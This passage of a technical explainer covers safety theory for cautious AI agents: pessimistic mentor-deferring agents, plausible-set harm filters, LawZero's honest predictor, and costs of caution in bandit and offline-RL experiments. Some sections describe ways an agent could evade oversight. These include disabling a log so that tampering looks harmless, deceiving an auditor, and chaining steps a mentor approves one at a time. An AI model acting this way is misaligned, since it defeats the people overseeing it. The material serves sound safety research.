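4. In the twin, any action that causes E earns nothing from then on, so the worst case for that action is 0. The agent picks an action with a better worst case, or defers to the mentor if there isn't one.

The twin protects the agent even though it is a false world. The true world has to be in the set because the evidence supports it, and the evidence supports the twin equally well until E happens. The agent also doesn't need a safety map, because it treats any sufficiently simple event that has never happened before as possibly ruinous, whether or not a designer would have called it unsafe.

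The protection requires extreme pessimism. If the true world has a prior of 0.01 and its twin is a thousand times less probable, w_E is 0.00001. To keep the risk of causing E below 5%, β has to be at least 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the agent starts with a much higher weight on the true world. That weight could rise to nearly 1, but the twin would still be a thousand times less probable.

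The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The true world is on the list and has some prior weight.
- The list also contains the twin for each event the theorem covers. Cohen and Hutter arrange this by listing every world that a program can simulate within limits on time and memory.
- The true rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so the agent considers zero reward possible but never actually receives it.
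- The mentor won't cause E. Otherwise the theorem only ensures that the agent probably won't be the one to do it.

Even a very pessimistic agent can act differently from its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice the reward of tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. An outside observer testing for bias will eventually become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, which would be unlikely if the mentor had made them all.

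Suppose the theorem covers the event "the observer becomes 99% certain". With β close enough to 1, the agent probably won't make the choice that takes the observer to 99%, so the mentor will probably make it, after the agent has made a long run of choices. The theorem attributes an event to whoever takes the last step, so it doesn't rule out an agent whose earlier actions lead to a point where an ordinary action by the mentor completes a disaster.

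### An averaging agent with a mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar guarantee without a set. Their agent averages over all its worlds, but its prior allows for rewards as low as −L, while the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. It also learns from a mentor by following it at random times, less and less often.

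If the agent thinks some new situation has probability q of bringing a reward of −L from then on, its expected value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 − q × L = 1 − (L + 1)q.

This is −1 or lower once q reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of ruin makes the agent hand over. A world with very little weight can therefore block an averaging agent if the designer makes the imagined loss large enough.

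The agent is never the first to cause E if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant that the proof doesn't calculate. Extending this guarantee to events whose shortest programs are ten bits longer requires an L about a thousand times as large.

Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the prior gives the true environment some weight w, but w doesn't appear in this safety bound. The prior covers every environment that a program can simulate, and the proof uses the ruinous variants of all the environments that fit the history. The weight matters for how often the agent needs its mentor. The expected number of times it hands over for safety is at most

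L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each later reward. As w approaches zero, this limit grows without bound. If the true environment were missing, the theorem would no longer promise that the agent would ever become independent.

No computer can evaluate a prior over every such environment, so the agent is a mathematical ideal, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They also note that the protection could fail if a mentor takes over a situation the agent has already made hard to rescue, or if the agent builds a successor without the same restraint.

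### How far the true theory can fall

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers an agent's whole lifetime, but a safety filter that checks one proposed action at a time needs a limit on the risk of that action. In the committee from the first section, the highest estimate of harm provided this limit, but any member with a frightening theory could block every action. The filter should ignore members whose theories have become implausible, without ignoring the one who is right.

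Bengio and colleagues show how far the true theory's posterior can fall while the evidence comes in. Suppose the true theory has posterior p, and let P(z) be the probability it gives to the next observation z. Let M(z) be the average probability of z over all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the true theory's posterior after seeing z is p × P(z)/M(z), and the inverse of that is M(z)/(p × P(z)). Since the observations really do follow P, the expected inverse is

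Σ P(z) × M(z)/(p × P(z)) = Σ M(z)/p ≤ 1/p.

The sum covers only observations that are possible under the true theory, so the M(z) terms add up to at most 1, and the inverse therefore never rises on average.

Suppose a folder is shared, and an agent gives "shared" and "disposable" a probability of 1/2 each. As before, a directory listing looks old for 40% of shared folders and 60% of disposable ones. If the listing looks old, the posterior of "shared" falls to 0.4 and the inverse of that posterior rises from 2 to 2.5. If it looks recent, the posterior rises to 0.6 and the inverse falls to about 1.67. The average inverse is 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.6 × 1.67 = 2, the same as before the agent saw the listing.

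A positive quantity that never rises on average can't often become very large. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price. If a share had more than a 5% chance of reaching twenty times its starting price, a buyer who sold at that point would make a profit on average, which is impossible if the price never rises on average. So the inverse has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching twenty times its starting value. In general, with probability at least 1 − δ,

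posterior of the true theory ≥ δ × its prior, at every moment.

This holds even when the observations aren't independent, so it applies to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. It covers the agent's whole run, however long.

### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues use this result to decide which theories to keep. They rank the theories from highest to lowest posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least a fraction t of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. We call t the *inclusion threshold*. With posteriors of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and a threshold of 0.1, the second theory stays because 0.30 is a third of 0.90. The third is dropped because 0.08 is about 8% of 0.98, and the fourth is dropped because 0.02 is 2% of 1.

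The total can't exceed 1, so any theory whose posterior is at least t stays in the set. If t is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory always stays in the set. When it does, the highest estimate of harm in the set is at least the true risk for every action the agent considers. So with probability at least 1 − δ, a filter that rejects an action when this estimate exceeds 1% will never pass an action whose true risk is above 1%.

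The price is a large set. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and δ is 0.05, t has to be below 0.0005. Bengio and colleagues prove that the set is always finite, because each added theory multiplies the total posterior by at least 1/(1 − t). If the top theory has a posterior of 0.1, the number of theories N must satisfy

0.1 × (1/(1 − t))^(N − 1) ≤ 1,

which allows about 4,600 theories at t = 0.0005. That limit is looser than it needs to be. Since the theories are in order, each of them has at least the posterior of the last one, and the last one has at least a fraction t of the total. Counting this way gives a maximum of about 1,800, with one theory at 0.1 and 1,800 others at 0.0005 each. Any one of them can block an action.

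More evidence usually shrinks the set. If the top theory reaches a posterior of 0.9, at most about 200 theories can remain at the same threshold. But the threshold t depends on the true theory's prior, which the designer doesn't know. If the prior could be as low as one in a million, t must be below 0.00000005, and the set could contain millions of theories.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't use a set. It is the largest product of any theory's posterior and its estimate of harm, divided by δ times the true theory's prior. With the same numbers, the divisor is 0.0005, so a theory with a posterior of only 0.001 and a harm estimate of 50% gives a bound of 1, which provides the filter with no information.

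A simpler theorem applies when the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the theories are all distinct. After enough observations, the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm will give a risk estimate at least as high as the true risk, so the filter can use that theory alone. The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so a filter can't determine whether it has reached that number.

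### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these filters on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent knows each arm's random ten-bit string but not the machine's own ten-bit string. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where its string and the machine's both have a 1, and payouts vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

The machine explodes and the episode ends if a single payout exceeds a fixed limit of about the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode. The most rewarding arms are therefore often the most dangerous. The agent chooses arms at random but favours those with higher expected rewards. The episode also ends if the filter rejects every arm. Each episode lasts up to 25 steps, and each filter ran for 10,000 episodes.

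There are 1,024 possible hidden strings, each with the same prior probability. The agent considers all of them, so the true string is always in its set.

| Filter | Result |
|---|---|
| Most cautious theory, small inclusion threshold | Blocked almost every action, so few deaths and little reward |
| Most cautious theory, middling threshold | About as good as averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
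| Most cautious theory, threshold near 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so frequent deaths |
| Average over all theories | No deaths at a strict risk limit, frequent deaths at a loose one |

The filter based on independent draws was about as cautious as the one with a small inclusion threshold, even though the draws in this task aren't independent.

Each string has a prior of 1/1,024, so guaranteeing that these filters keep the truth in the set with 95% probability requires a threshold below about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem gives no guarantee. A designer who tunes the threshold until the filter performs well may therefore lose the guarantee that was the reason for using this filter.

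Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the filter's estimate was at least as high as the true risk, using an agent that chose arms at random. With large thresholds, this happened much more often than the theorem required, but the estimate was usually too low for arms that had a 50% chance of exploding. Most of the overestimates came from less dangerous arms. The overall rate can therefore be high even when the filter often underestimates the risk of the actions it should block.

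### When every theory on the list is false

The truth was always among the slot-machine agent's 1,024 strings. Bengio and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen when the truth is not in the set. Suppose the coin is fair, but an agent considers only two theories, that it lands heads 90% of the time and that it lands heads 10% of the time, and gives each a prior of 1/2.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 9, and each tail divides them by 9. The odds therefore depend only on how many more heads than tails there have been, and with a fair coin that difference keeps rising and falling without settling. The agent becomes almost certain of one theory, later of the other, and keeps switching forever.

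An agent can't detect this from its plausible set, because high confidence in a theory shows only that it fits better than the others on the list. Four more heads than tails make the odds 6,561 to 1, so the second theory's posterior falls to about 0.00015, and an agent with an inclusion threshold of 0.0005 drops it. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the difference has a 76% chance of being at least four in one direction or the other, so the agent usually ends up with a single theory that is badly wrong.

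If one false theory fits the data better than any other, the posterior eventually settles on it, at least when the observations are independent draws. This can be harmless if the theory is accurate about everything that affects safety. But a theory can predict ordinary activity on a file server better than any other and still be wrong about a rare command that destroys shared work.

A designer could check how well the top theories predict new data in absolute terms. In the coin example, either theory, if true, would predict at least nine tosses in ten correctly on average, but the actual rate would be about five in ten. The test would expose that problem quickly, but it would miss a theory whose only error concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

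A designer could also add a world called "something else", in which no action is safe. This world would block every action while it stayed in the set, and no evidence would count against it because it predicts nothing in particular. The twins in Cohen and Hutter's proof are a more selective version of this idea, since they make an action dangerous only if it causes something unprecedented.

Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial theories, much as cautious people consider what could go wrong without describing the whole world. They leave finding such bounds as an open problem. A partial theory, such as "this path leads to somebody's files", is much more likely to be true than a complete model of the server. Infra-Bayesianism also uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

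### Real harm and recorded harm

A list that includes the true theory can also include a false one that the data will never rule out. Two theories discussed earlier are that a signal means harm has occurred and that it means harm has been recorded. They predict the same data as long as the recording system works, so no number of accurate records will change their relative odds.

The guarantee about the true theory requires the data to follow that theory, so it also fails once the recording breaks and the data follow the theory about records instead. Suppose an agent switches off a logging program and then deletes a shared folder. The theory about real harm gives a 99% probability that the next log entry will report harm, and the theory about records gives 1%. The log reports no harm. If the odds were even before, they're now 99 to 1 in favour of the theory about records, which is false. After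 a second such episode, the posterior of the theory about real harm is about 0.0001, and an agent with an inclusion threshold of 0.0005 drops it. Each successful act of tampering makes tampering look more harmless to the agent.

The agent can be safe only if it avoids the first failure. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough inclusion threshold, both theories very probably stay in the set until that failure. If the theory about real harm treats tampering with the log as harmful, the most cautious estimate of harm from tampering is high, and the filter blocks it. An averaging filter would also block it if that theory still had enough weight. Both filters depend on a prior that gives the theory about real harm enough weight, because the data can't distinguish the two theories.

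Having a person check the files by hand and record whether any are missing would not fully solve the problem. As long as the log is accurate, this audit agrees with it, so the audit can't distinguish the theory that harm means missing files from the theory that harm means an entry in the log. A designer could run a harmless test by breaking the log on purpose, deleting some dummy files and giving the agent the correct answer. This would count against the theory that harm means an entry in the log, but not against the theory that harm means an entry in the log or in the auditor's report. The second theory would still be a problem because an agent might be able to deceive the auditor too.

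### LawZero's predictor

A large team led by Yoshua Bengio addresses this problem in a design for an AI that only makes predictions. The nonprofit LawZero wants such an AI to predict honestly without pursuing goals of its own (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical argument.

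The design keeps "X was reported" separate from "X is true". Before training, a program turns most sources into statements of the first kind, such as "the log entry for noon was 'no harm'". During training, the predictor also has to evaluate "there was no harm at noon" as a possible explanation for that entry. A user can then ask whether harm occurred, rather than what a log would show or a person would say.

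This gives the two theories different names, but the data still don't show which is true. Bengio and colleagues assume that factual explanations will tend to win because one fact can account for many reports. If the folder is intact, that explains the log, the backup and the owner's report. If the log was disabled, the backup and the owner's report each need a further explanation. The argument is plausible when there are several independent sources, and weaker when an agent controls most of them. The 2026 paper treats it as a premise that researchers still have to test. It also acknowledges that a model could hold beliefs it can't express in words, so questions alone might not reveal all of them.

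The main theorem in that paper concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a predictor that systematically hides risks. Among predictors that fit the training objective equally well, let R be the largest share that would be dangerous before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. With invented values of one in a billion for R and 1,000 for C, the probability would be at most one in a million. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a predictor for what happens after someone uses its predictions.

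The theorem doesn't cover harm that one honest mistake can cause, such as deleting a shared folder. Its safety filter also uses the predictor's overall estimate of harm instead of the highest estimate in a set, so other theories can again override a true theory that has little weight.

The theorem measures safety relative to the posterior that the predictor is meant to match, and that posterior could be wrong about the world. Whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards is, in the paper's words, "not settled by our theorems". A predictor could match its posterior perfectly and still give the wrong answer about a symbolic link that neither its data nor its prior revealed.

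## What caution costs and how checking reduces the cost

The more worlds an agent keeps in its plausible set, the more likely the set is to contain the true one. But each extra world can block actions that would have done no harm. This loss depends on how the agent's designer defines worst-case planning and on whether the agent can learn more before it acts.

### Worst payoff and largest regret

With both worlds possible, a maximin agent always leaves the folder alone, because checking first would lose 0.2 if the folder were shared.

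Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available in the same world. An action's regret is how far its payoff falls short of the best action's payoff. The best action is to delete the folder if it is disposable, for a payoff of +1, and to leave it if it is shared, for a payoff of 0.

| Action | Worst payoff | Regret if disposable | Regret if shared | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
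| Delete | −100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Leave | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Check first | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Checking has the lowest maximum regret, so a minimax-regret agent checks. The plausible-set agent may also check, and the maximin agent with a credal set from 0.001 to 0.1 did. These three agents and the one that uses plain maximin over worlds are all cautious, but only the last gives up the whole value of the task to avoid losing 0.2.

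*Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) explains how maximin and regret differ. A low worst-case payoff can mean that a plan is bad, or only that every plan does badly in that world. No action can earn more than 0 when the folder is shared, yet maximin chooses a plan based only on that world. Regret is the best achievable payoff in a world minus the plan's payoff there, so a hard world counts against a plan only if another plan would have done better in it.

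Extreme maximin has also done poorly in experiments. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett (2003), who found that learners that always maximised their worst-case return did themselves more harm than good.

Minimax regret can lead an agent to risk destroying shared files if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose clearing a disposable folder were worth 200 and the agent couldn't check whether the folder was shared. Leaving the folder would have a regret of 200 if it was disposable, and deleting it would have a regret of 100 if it was shared. A minimax-regret agent would therefore delete the folder, while a maximin agent would leave it. A designer who wants to rule out destroying shared files still needs a safety map.

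### Slot machines with a trap

Aryal and colleagues tested their infra-Bayesian agent on simulated slot machines with two arms, each of which normally pays 1 or nothing. On one machine, the chance of a payout could change at every step, perhaps because an adversary was choosing it. The agent knew only that this chance stayed between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. It always pulled arm 2, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4.

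Arm 2 has the lower worst-case regret because it can fall at most 0.3 short of arm 1 on a pull (0.4 against 0.7), while arm 1 can fall 0.5 short of arm 2. The classical agents in the comparison had priors that put all their weight on one corner of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior would also have pulled arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent keeps pulling arm 2 however often arm 1 yields more, which makes sense if past rewards carry no information about the next one but otherwise gives up a good deal of reward.

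Another experiment, the trap bandit, shows more about what an agent loses by being cautious. One arm gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent has to learn which is which. In risky worlds, but not in safe ones, the arm that gives rewards more often is also a trap that occasionally takes away 1,000 points. The agent has to pull one of the arms at every step.

The infra-Bayesian agent assigned probabilities to which arm was better but not to whether the world was risky, and it planned for the worse case. Two kinds of Bayesian agent assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The greedy one always pulled the arm with the higher expected value. The other used Thompson sampling, drawing one world at random from its posterior and acting as if that world were true. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with an agent that knows the true world.

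| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
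| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0% | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did exactly as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior, without needing that prior. But in mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the greedy Bayesian's.

In a safe world, avoiding the better arm loses 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per pull. The largest regrets, 40 and 960, are consistent with runs of 100 pulls, so each pull of a trapped arm loses an average of 9.6 points relative to the other arm. This matches a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points, which makes the trapped arm worth 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 points per pull, 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3.

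The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 9.6 means that it pulled the trapped arm once in a hundred pulls. It learned from the payouts which arm was better, then avoided it. It did the same in safe worlds, where its median regret of 39.6 means that it pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior pulled the trapped arm about 63 times in the median run. At a 1% chance of an accident per pull, half of all runs have had one by the 69th pull, so this agent probably kept pulling the trapped arm until an accident changed its beliefs.

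### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability that the world is risky. Once an agent knows which arm pays better, avoiding that arm saves 9.6 points a pull if the world is risky and loses 0.4 if it is safe. Avoiding it is better on average when

9.6q > 0.4(1 − q),

or when q is above 0.4/10 = 4%.

At q = 1%, always pulling the better arm loses an average of 0.01 × 960 = 9.6 points over a hundred pulls. Always avoiding it loses 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, so caution loses about four times as many points. Comparing the median losses, 0.4 and 39.6, makes the ratio look like a hundred, because the median doesn't reflect the rare runs that end in disaster.

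A greedy Bayesian with a prior of 10% would avoid the better arm just as the infra-Bayesian agent does, and would lose just as much in safe worlds. The experiment therefore shows how badly an averaging agent can do when its prior is below 4%, not that averaging is unsafe in general. The prior that failed was extreme, off by a factor of 99, but a prior of 3% would have led to the same first choices.

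The remaining dispute is whether anyone can know that q is below 4%. Suppose a designer has records of earlier runs in which someone pulled the better arm 100 times. A trapped arm goes off at least once in 63% of such runs, so if q were 4%, about 2.5% of all runs would include an accident. The designer would need 117 runs without an accident to rule out a q of 4% or more with 95% confidence. If accidents cost 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the break-even q would fall to 0.4% and the designer would need about 1,200 runs. An agent that meets a new kind of situation won't have such records, though a casino might.

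Switching to minimax regret doesn't help here. Across a hundred pulls, the largest possible regret is 40 for avoiding the better arm and 960 for pulling it, so a minimax-regret agent that has to commit to one arm also avoids the better one. Minimax regret did better than maximin in the folder example only because an easy, harmless check was available.

### Pessimism when learning from fixed data

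Two-armed slot machines are very simple. Evidence from larger problems comes from offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience without trying anything out. It can train a world model on the records and practise inside the model. But the model is unreliable in situations the records don't cover, and an agent practising in it tends to learn to choose actions the model overrates.

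In 2020, two methods dealt with this by making the agent pessimistic. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, reduced the reward wherever the model might be wrong:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, u is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, every policy earns at least as much in reality as in the penalised model. But Yu and colleagues estimated u from the spread of the model's own predictions, which might be too small, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the program they ran.

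*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a hard limit. If the agent can't be confident that the model is accurate for some state and action, the model sends it to a halt state, where it gets a low reward forever. This method did best in 12 of 20 benchmark tests, compared with 5 for the strongest earlier method. A soft penalty is less strict, because the agent can pass briefly through unfamiliar states and return to familiar ones.

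Kidambi and colleagues also worked out a limit on how much reward an agent could lose through their form of pessimism. Apart from errors in the model and the planning, the limit depends on how soon the best policy would enter unfamiliar territory. If each later reward counts for 1% less than the one before, that part of the limit has a weight of 0.90 for a policy that gets there after 10 steps and 0.007 for one that gets there after 500. Pessimism therefore loses the agent little reward if the records already cover most of a good route, but it may lose a lot if every good route starts somewhere new.

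Penalties of this kind are still common. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as a frequent choice for agents that learn from fixed data with a world model. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies one to learning for real robots.

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) examined whether an averaging agent could do as well without penalties. They started with a two-armed slot machine and records of only one arm, which paid out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent chose that arm for all 100 pulls, whatever the other arm would have paid. The averaging agent tried the unknown arm for a while and then settled on the better one. It did much better than the penalised agent when the unknown arm paid more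 than the known one, and slightly worse when the unknown arm paid less.

For example, if ten trial pulls are enough to judge an unknown arm (an invented figure), the agent loses 3 points on an arm that pays 20% of the time and gains 30 on one that pays 80%. The trial is worthwhile because no single pull can lose more than one payout. But if the arm were a trap like the one in the previous experiment, ten pulls would lose an average of 96 points.

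Ni and colleagues then trained an agent to maximise its average reward across 100 learned models. They did not penalise uncertainty, and they gave the agent a memory so that it could adapt while running. They tested it on 33 datasets from simulated robots, using a scale on which random behaviour scores about 0 and expert behaviour about 100.

| Tasks | Averaging agent, no penalty | Best pessimistic method with a world model |
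|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Robot hand (6 datasets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Maze (6 datasets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The last column gives the best result from several methods, so the comparison slightly favors it. Even allowing for that, the averaging agent scored lower in all four collections, and much lower in the mazes. It set a new best average on 7 of the 33 datasets, but only 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

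Its results depended on the quality and range of the recorded behaviour. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets that recorded poor behaviour, and on 5 of 7 that recorded middling behaviour across a fair range of situations. On datasets that recorded decent behaviour in a narrow range of situations, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. This fits the slot-machine example. An agent has more to gain from trying something new if the recorded behaviour was bad. If the records are narrow, they cover fewer situations for its models to learn from.

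Adding a penalty to the same agent had no consistent effect. On the D4RL walking tasks, two mild penalties left the average almost unchanged, at 79.8 and 80.4, and the strongest cut it to 57.4. But on one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On the four maze tasks where the agent scored at all, every penalty tried lowered the average from 43.2 to 12.0 or less.

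Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, report a stronger result. Their method averaged 91.2 on 18 D4RL datasets, while the next-best method, which is pessimistic, averaged 88.2. They report a p-value of about 0.029 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.06, so the lead could be due to chance.

The method is called "pessimism-free" because it has no penalty for model uncertainty. It does penalise the agent for departing from a reference policy based on the recorded behaviour, and removing that penalty lowered scores by between 5% and 79%. The method also gives more weight to models whose predictions agree with the agent's current estimates of value. Weighting all ten models equally lowered scores by between 2% and 68%. So the method still keeps the agent close to the data, but without penalising model uncertainty.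 During training, the agent's models predicted higher rewards than it actually earned, so a designer couldn't use those predictions as a safe lower limit.

These results are good evidence that an agent can earn high average rewards without a penalty for uncertainty, at least with the right kind of records, but they are weak evidence about safety. The scores are averages from simulators, where a robot that falls loses at most the rest of one run. Ni and colleagues also chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained agents in the true environment and keeping the settings that scored best. This is common practice with these benchmarks, and their rivals did much the same, but nobody could do it where one bad run would be a disaster. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing the penalties back in safety-critical uses.

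### Checking, undoing, branching and asking

An agent often doesn't have to choose between taking a risk and giving up. The table compares some options for the folder at p = 0.1. The figures for moving the folder and asking a colleague are invented.

| Option | Assumptions | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | | −9.1 |
| Leave | | 0 |
| Check the owner, then decide | Costs 0.2 and is always right | 0.7 |
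| Move the folder aside, delete it after a month | 95% of owners of shared folders notice in time and lose 1 point, the rest lose 100 | about 0.3 |
| Ask a colleague, then decide | Costs 0.5, and the colleague wrongly approves 2% of shared folders | 0.2 |

Checking does best here because it is accurate and deducts few points. At p = 0.001, the plausible-set agent's check leaves it 0.1 points per folder behind the averaging agent. That gap is the 0.2 points the check deducts minus the average loss it prevents, or 0.2 − 100p. If an engineer halved the deduction, the gap would vanish, and nobody would have to settle whether p was really 0.001. In SafeCommit's simulation, a single probe per episode more than doubled the share of completed tasks.

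The check has to distinguish the worlds where the action is safe from those where it is harmful. Measuring the folder's size is easy and harmless, but it doesn't help if shared and disposable folders are equally large. The result also has to stay true until the agent acts.

An agent can choose an action it can undo without knowing which world it is in. For example, it can move a folder aside instead of deleting it. If nobody complains for a month, that is evidence that nobody needs the folder. This fails if the owner is on leave for six weeks, or if restoring the files can't undo the harm done while they were missing. A program that reads the folder every night might fail on the first night and send out a wrong invoice. Some actions have no reversible version. An agent can hold an email for ten minutes, but it can't take the email back once the recipient has read it.

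In the example, moving the folder aside leaves a 0.5% chance of losing shared work, and asking a colleague leaves a 0.2% chance. A strict safety map would rule out both, so a designer who wants to allow them has to set a risk limit in the map.

**Branching** means preparing several plans and choosing between them as evidence comes in. Engelen and colleagues give the example of a motor that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. The agent can set the motor to any c from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/8, and it succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)². If it must choose one setting in advance, its best choice is 1/2, but its chance of success could then be up to 1/4 lower than with the best setting for p. Preparing three settings (0, 1/2 and 1) reduces the largest shortfall to 1/16, and preparing five reduces it to 1/64, provided the agent ends up using the one closest to p.

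In the larger tests by Engelen and colleagues, most of the benefit came from the second plan. For a simulated data centre with uncertain cooling, adding a second plan cut the largest regret from 14.3 to 3.9, and using ten plans cut it to 0.8. The total reward in that problem can reach 2,080. For a drone in uncertain wind, a second plan cut the largest regret from 0.091 to 0.019 on a medium-sized map. These figures were estimated from 1,000 random conditions at a time, so worse conditions may exist. They also assume that the agent can pick the right plan without losing any reward.

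Picking the best plan can take a long time. In the data-centre test, the agent tried its plans in a fixed but unknown environment, for 100 steps each time. With ten plans, the agent had identified the best one after 10,000 trials in only about half the runs, although the plan it recommended was nearly as good. If a step took a minute in a real data centre, 10,000 trials would take almost two years. Preparing more plans makes it more likely that one of them fits, but it also makes it harder to find out which one.

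Trying out a plan also means running it, which might be dangerous in the true world. It is safer for all the plans to start with the same moves and branch only after the evidence arrives, as when the turning car first drove one square forward to see the oncoming car's colour. These shared moves have to be safe in every plausible world and leave a good plan available in each. For example, a robot that drives down a corridor to see whether the door at the end is open needs enough battery power left to reach the other exit if the door is closed.

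**Asking a person** works best when the person knows something the agent can't look up, or has authority the agent lacks. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also needs its mentor to show it new strategies.

Many systems instead rely on a person to watch and step in. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor who would never cause a disaster may still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one. For example, someone who approves commands one at a time might approve a link, then a move, then a deletion, which each look harmless but could together wipe a shared directory. Frequent questions also tire people, and attention can lapse even when the person only has to watch, as it did with the operator in Tempe, who was looking at a phone instead of the road.

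The colleague in the table wrongly approves 2% of shared folders. If tiredness raised that to 5%, asking would have an expected value of −0.1, and leaving the folder alone would be better. An agent can ask less often by running a quick check first and asking only about the cases the check doesn't settle.

### When the check itself is dangerous

The calculations so far are for a folder that can be opened without harm. Suppose that opening a shared folder has a probability r of corrupting it. At p = 0.1, the expected value of checking falls from 0.7 to 0.7 − 10r, so an averaging agent stops checking and leaves the folder alone once r is above 7%. A plausible-set agent with a strict safety map stops checking at any r above zero. Without checking, it can't rule out the shared-folder world, so it can never delete the folder.

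The trap bandit has the same problem in a worse form. The agent can detect the trap only by pulling the better arm and losing 1,000 points. To have a 95% chance of detecting a trap, it would have to be prepared to pull the arm 299 times. It can't undo a pull, and branching doesn't help because safe and risky worlds look the same until the loss occurs.

The information then has to come from somewhere else. An engineer could open the machine and look. Someone could study records of other people's pulls, although these may leave out machines that were removed after an accident. For a file server, the agent could try the command on a copy first. This is safe and often informative, but the copy has to contain the hazard. If the engineer who made it left out symbolic links, the deletion will work in the test but destroy the shared results on the real server.

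## How much computation each approach needs

An agent that can't test for a hazard on a copy can still look for it by calculating what would happen in every world it hasn't ruled out. For a single decision, this is often quick. In SafeCommit's simulation, each episode had at most six worlds and three actions, so the agent could find every certified action with 18 look-ups in the safety map. The computation grows much faster when each world is a combination of many facts, or when the agent has to plan several actions ahead.

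Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the time or memory it needs grows with the length of its description. They usually work with yes-or-no questions, such as "is there a policy worth at least 10?" These classes matter here:

- P: a computer can answer in polynomial time, for example in proportion to the square or cube of the length.
- NP: if the answer is yes, a computer can check a proof of it in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer.
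- coNP: the same, but for proofs that the answer is no.
- PSPACE: a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time.
- EXPTIME: a computer can answer in exponential time.
- Undecidable: no program gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs.

A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it also belongs to the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers doubt that one exists. These labels describe worst cases, so typical cases may be much easier.

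### Why sets of worlds are expensive

If a system has n possible states, an agent that can't see the current state may have to reason about any of the 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of states. Ten states give 1,023 sets, and forty give about a trillion.

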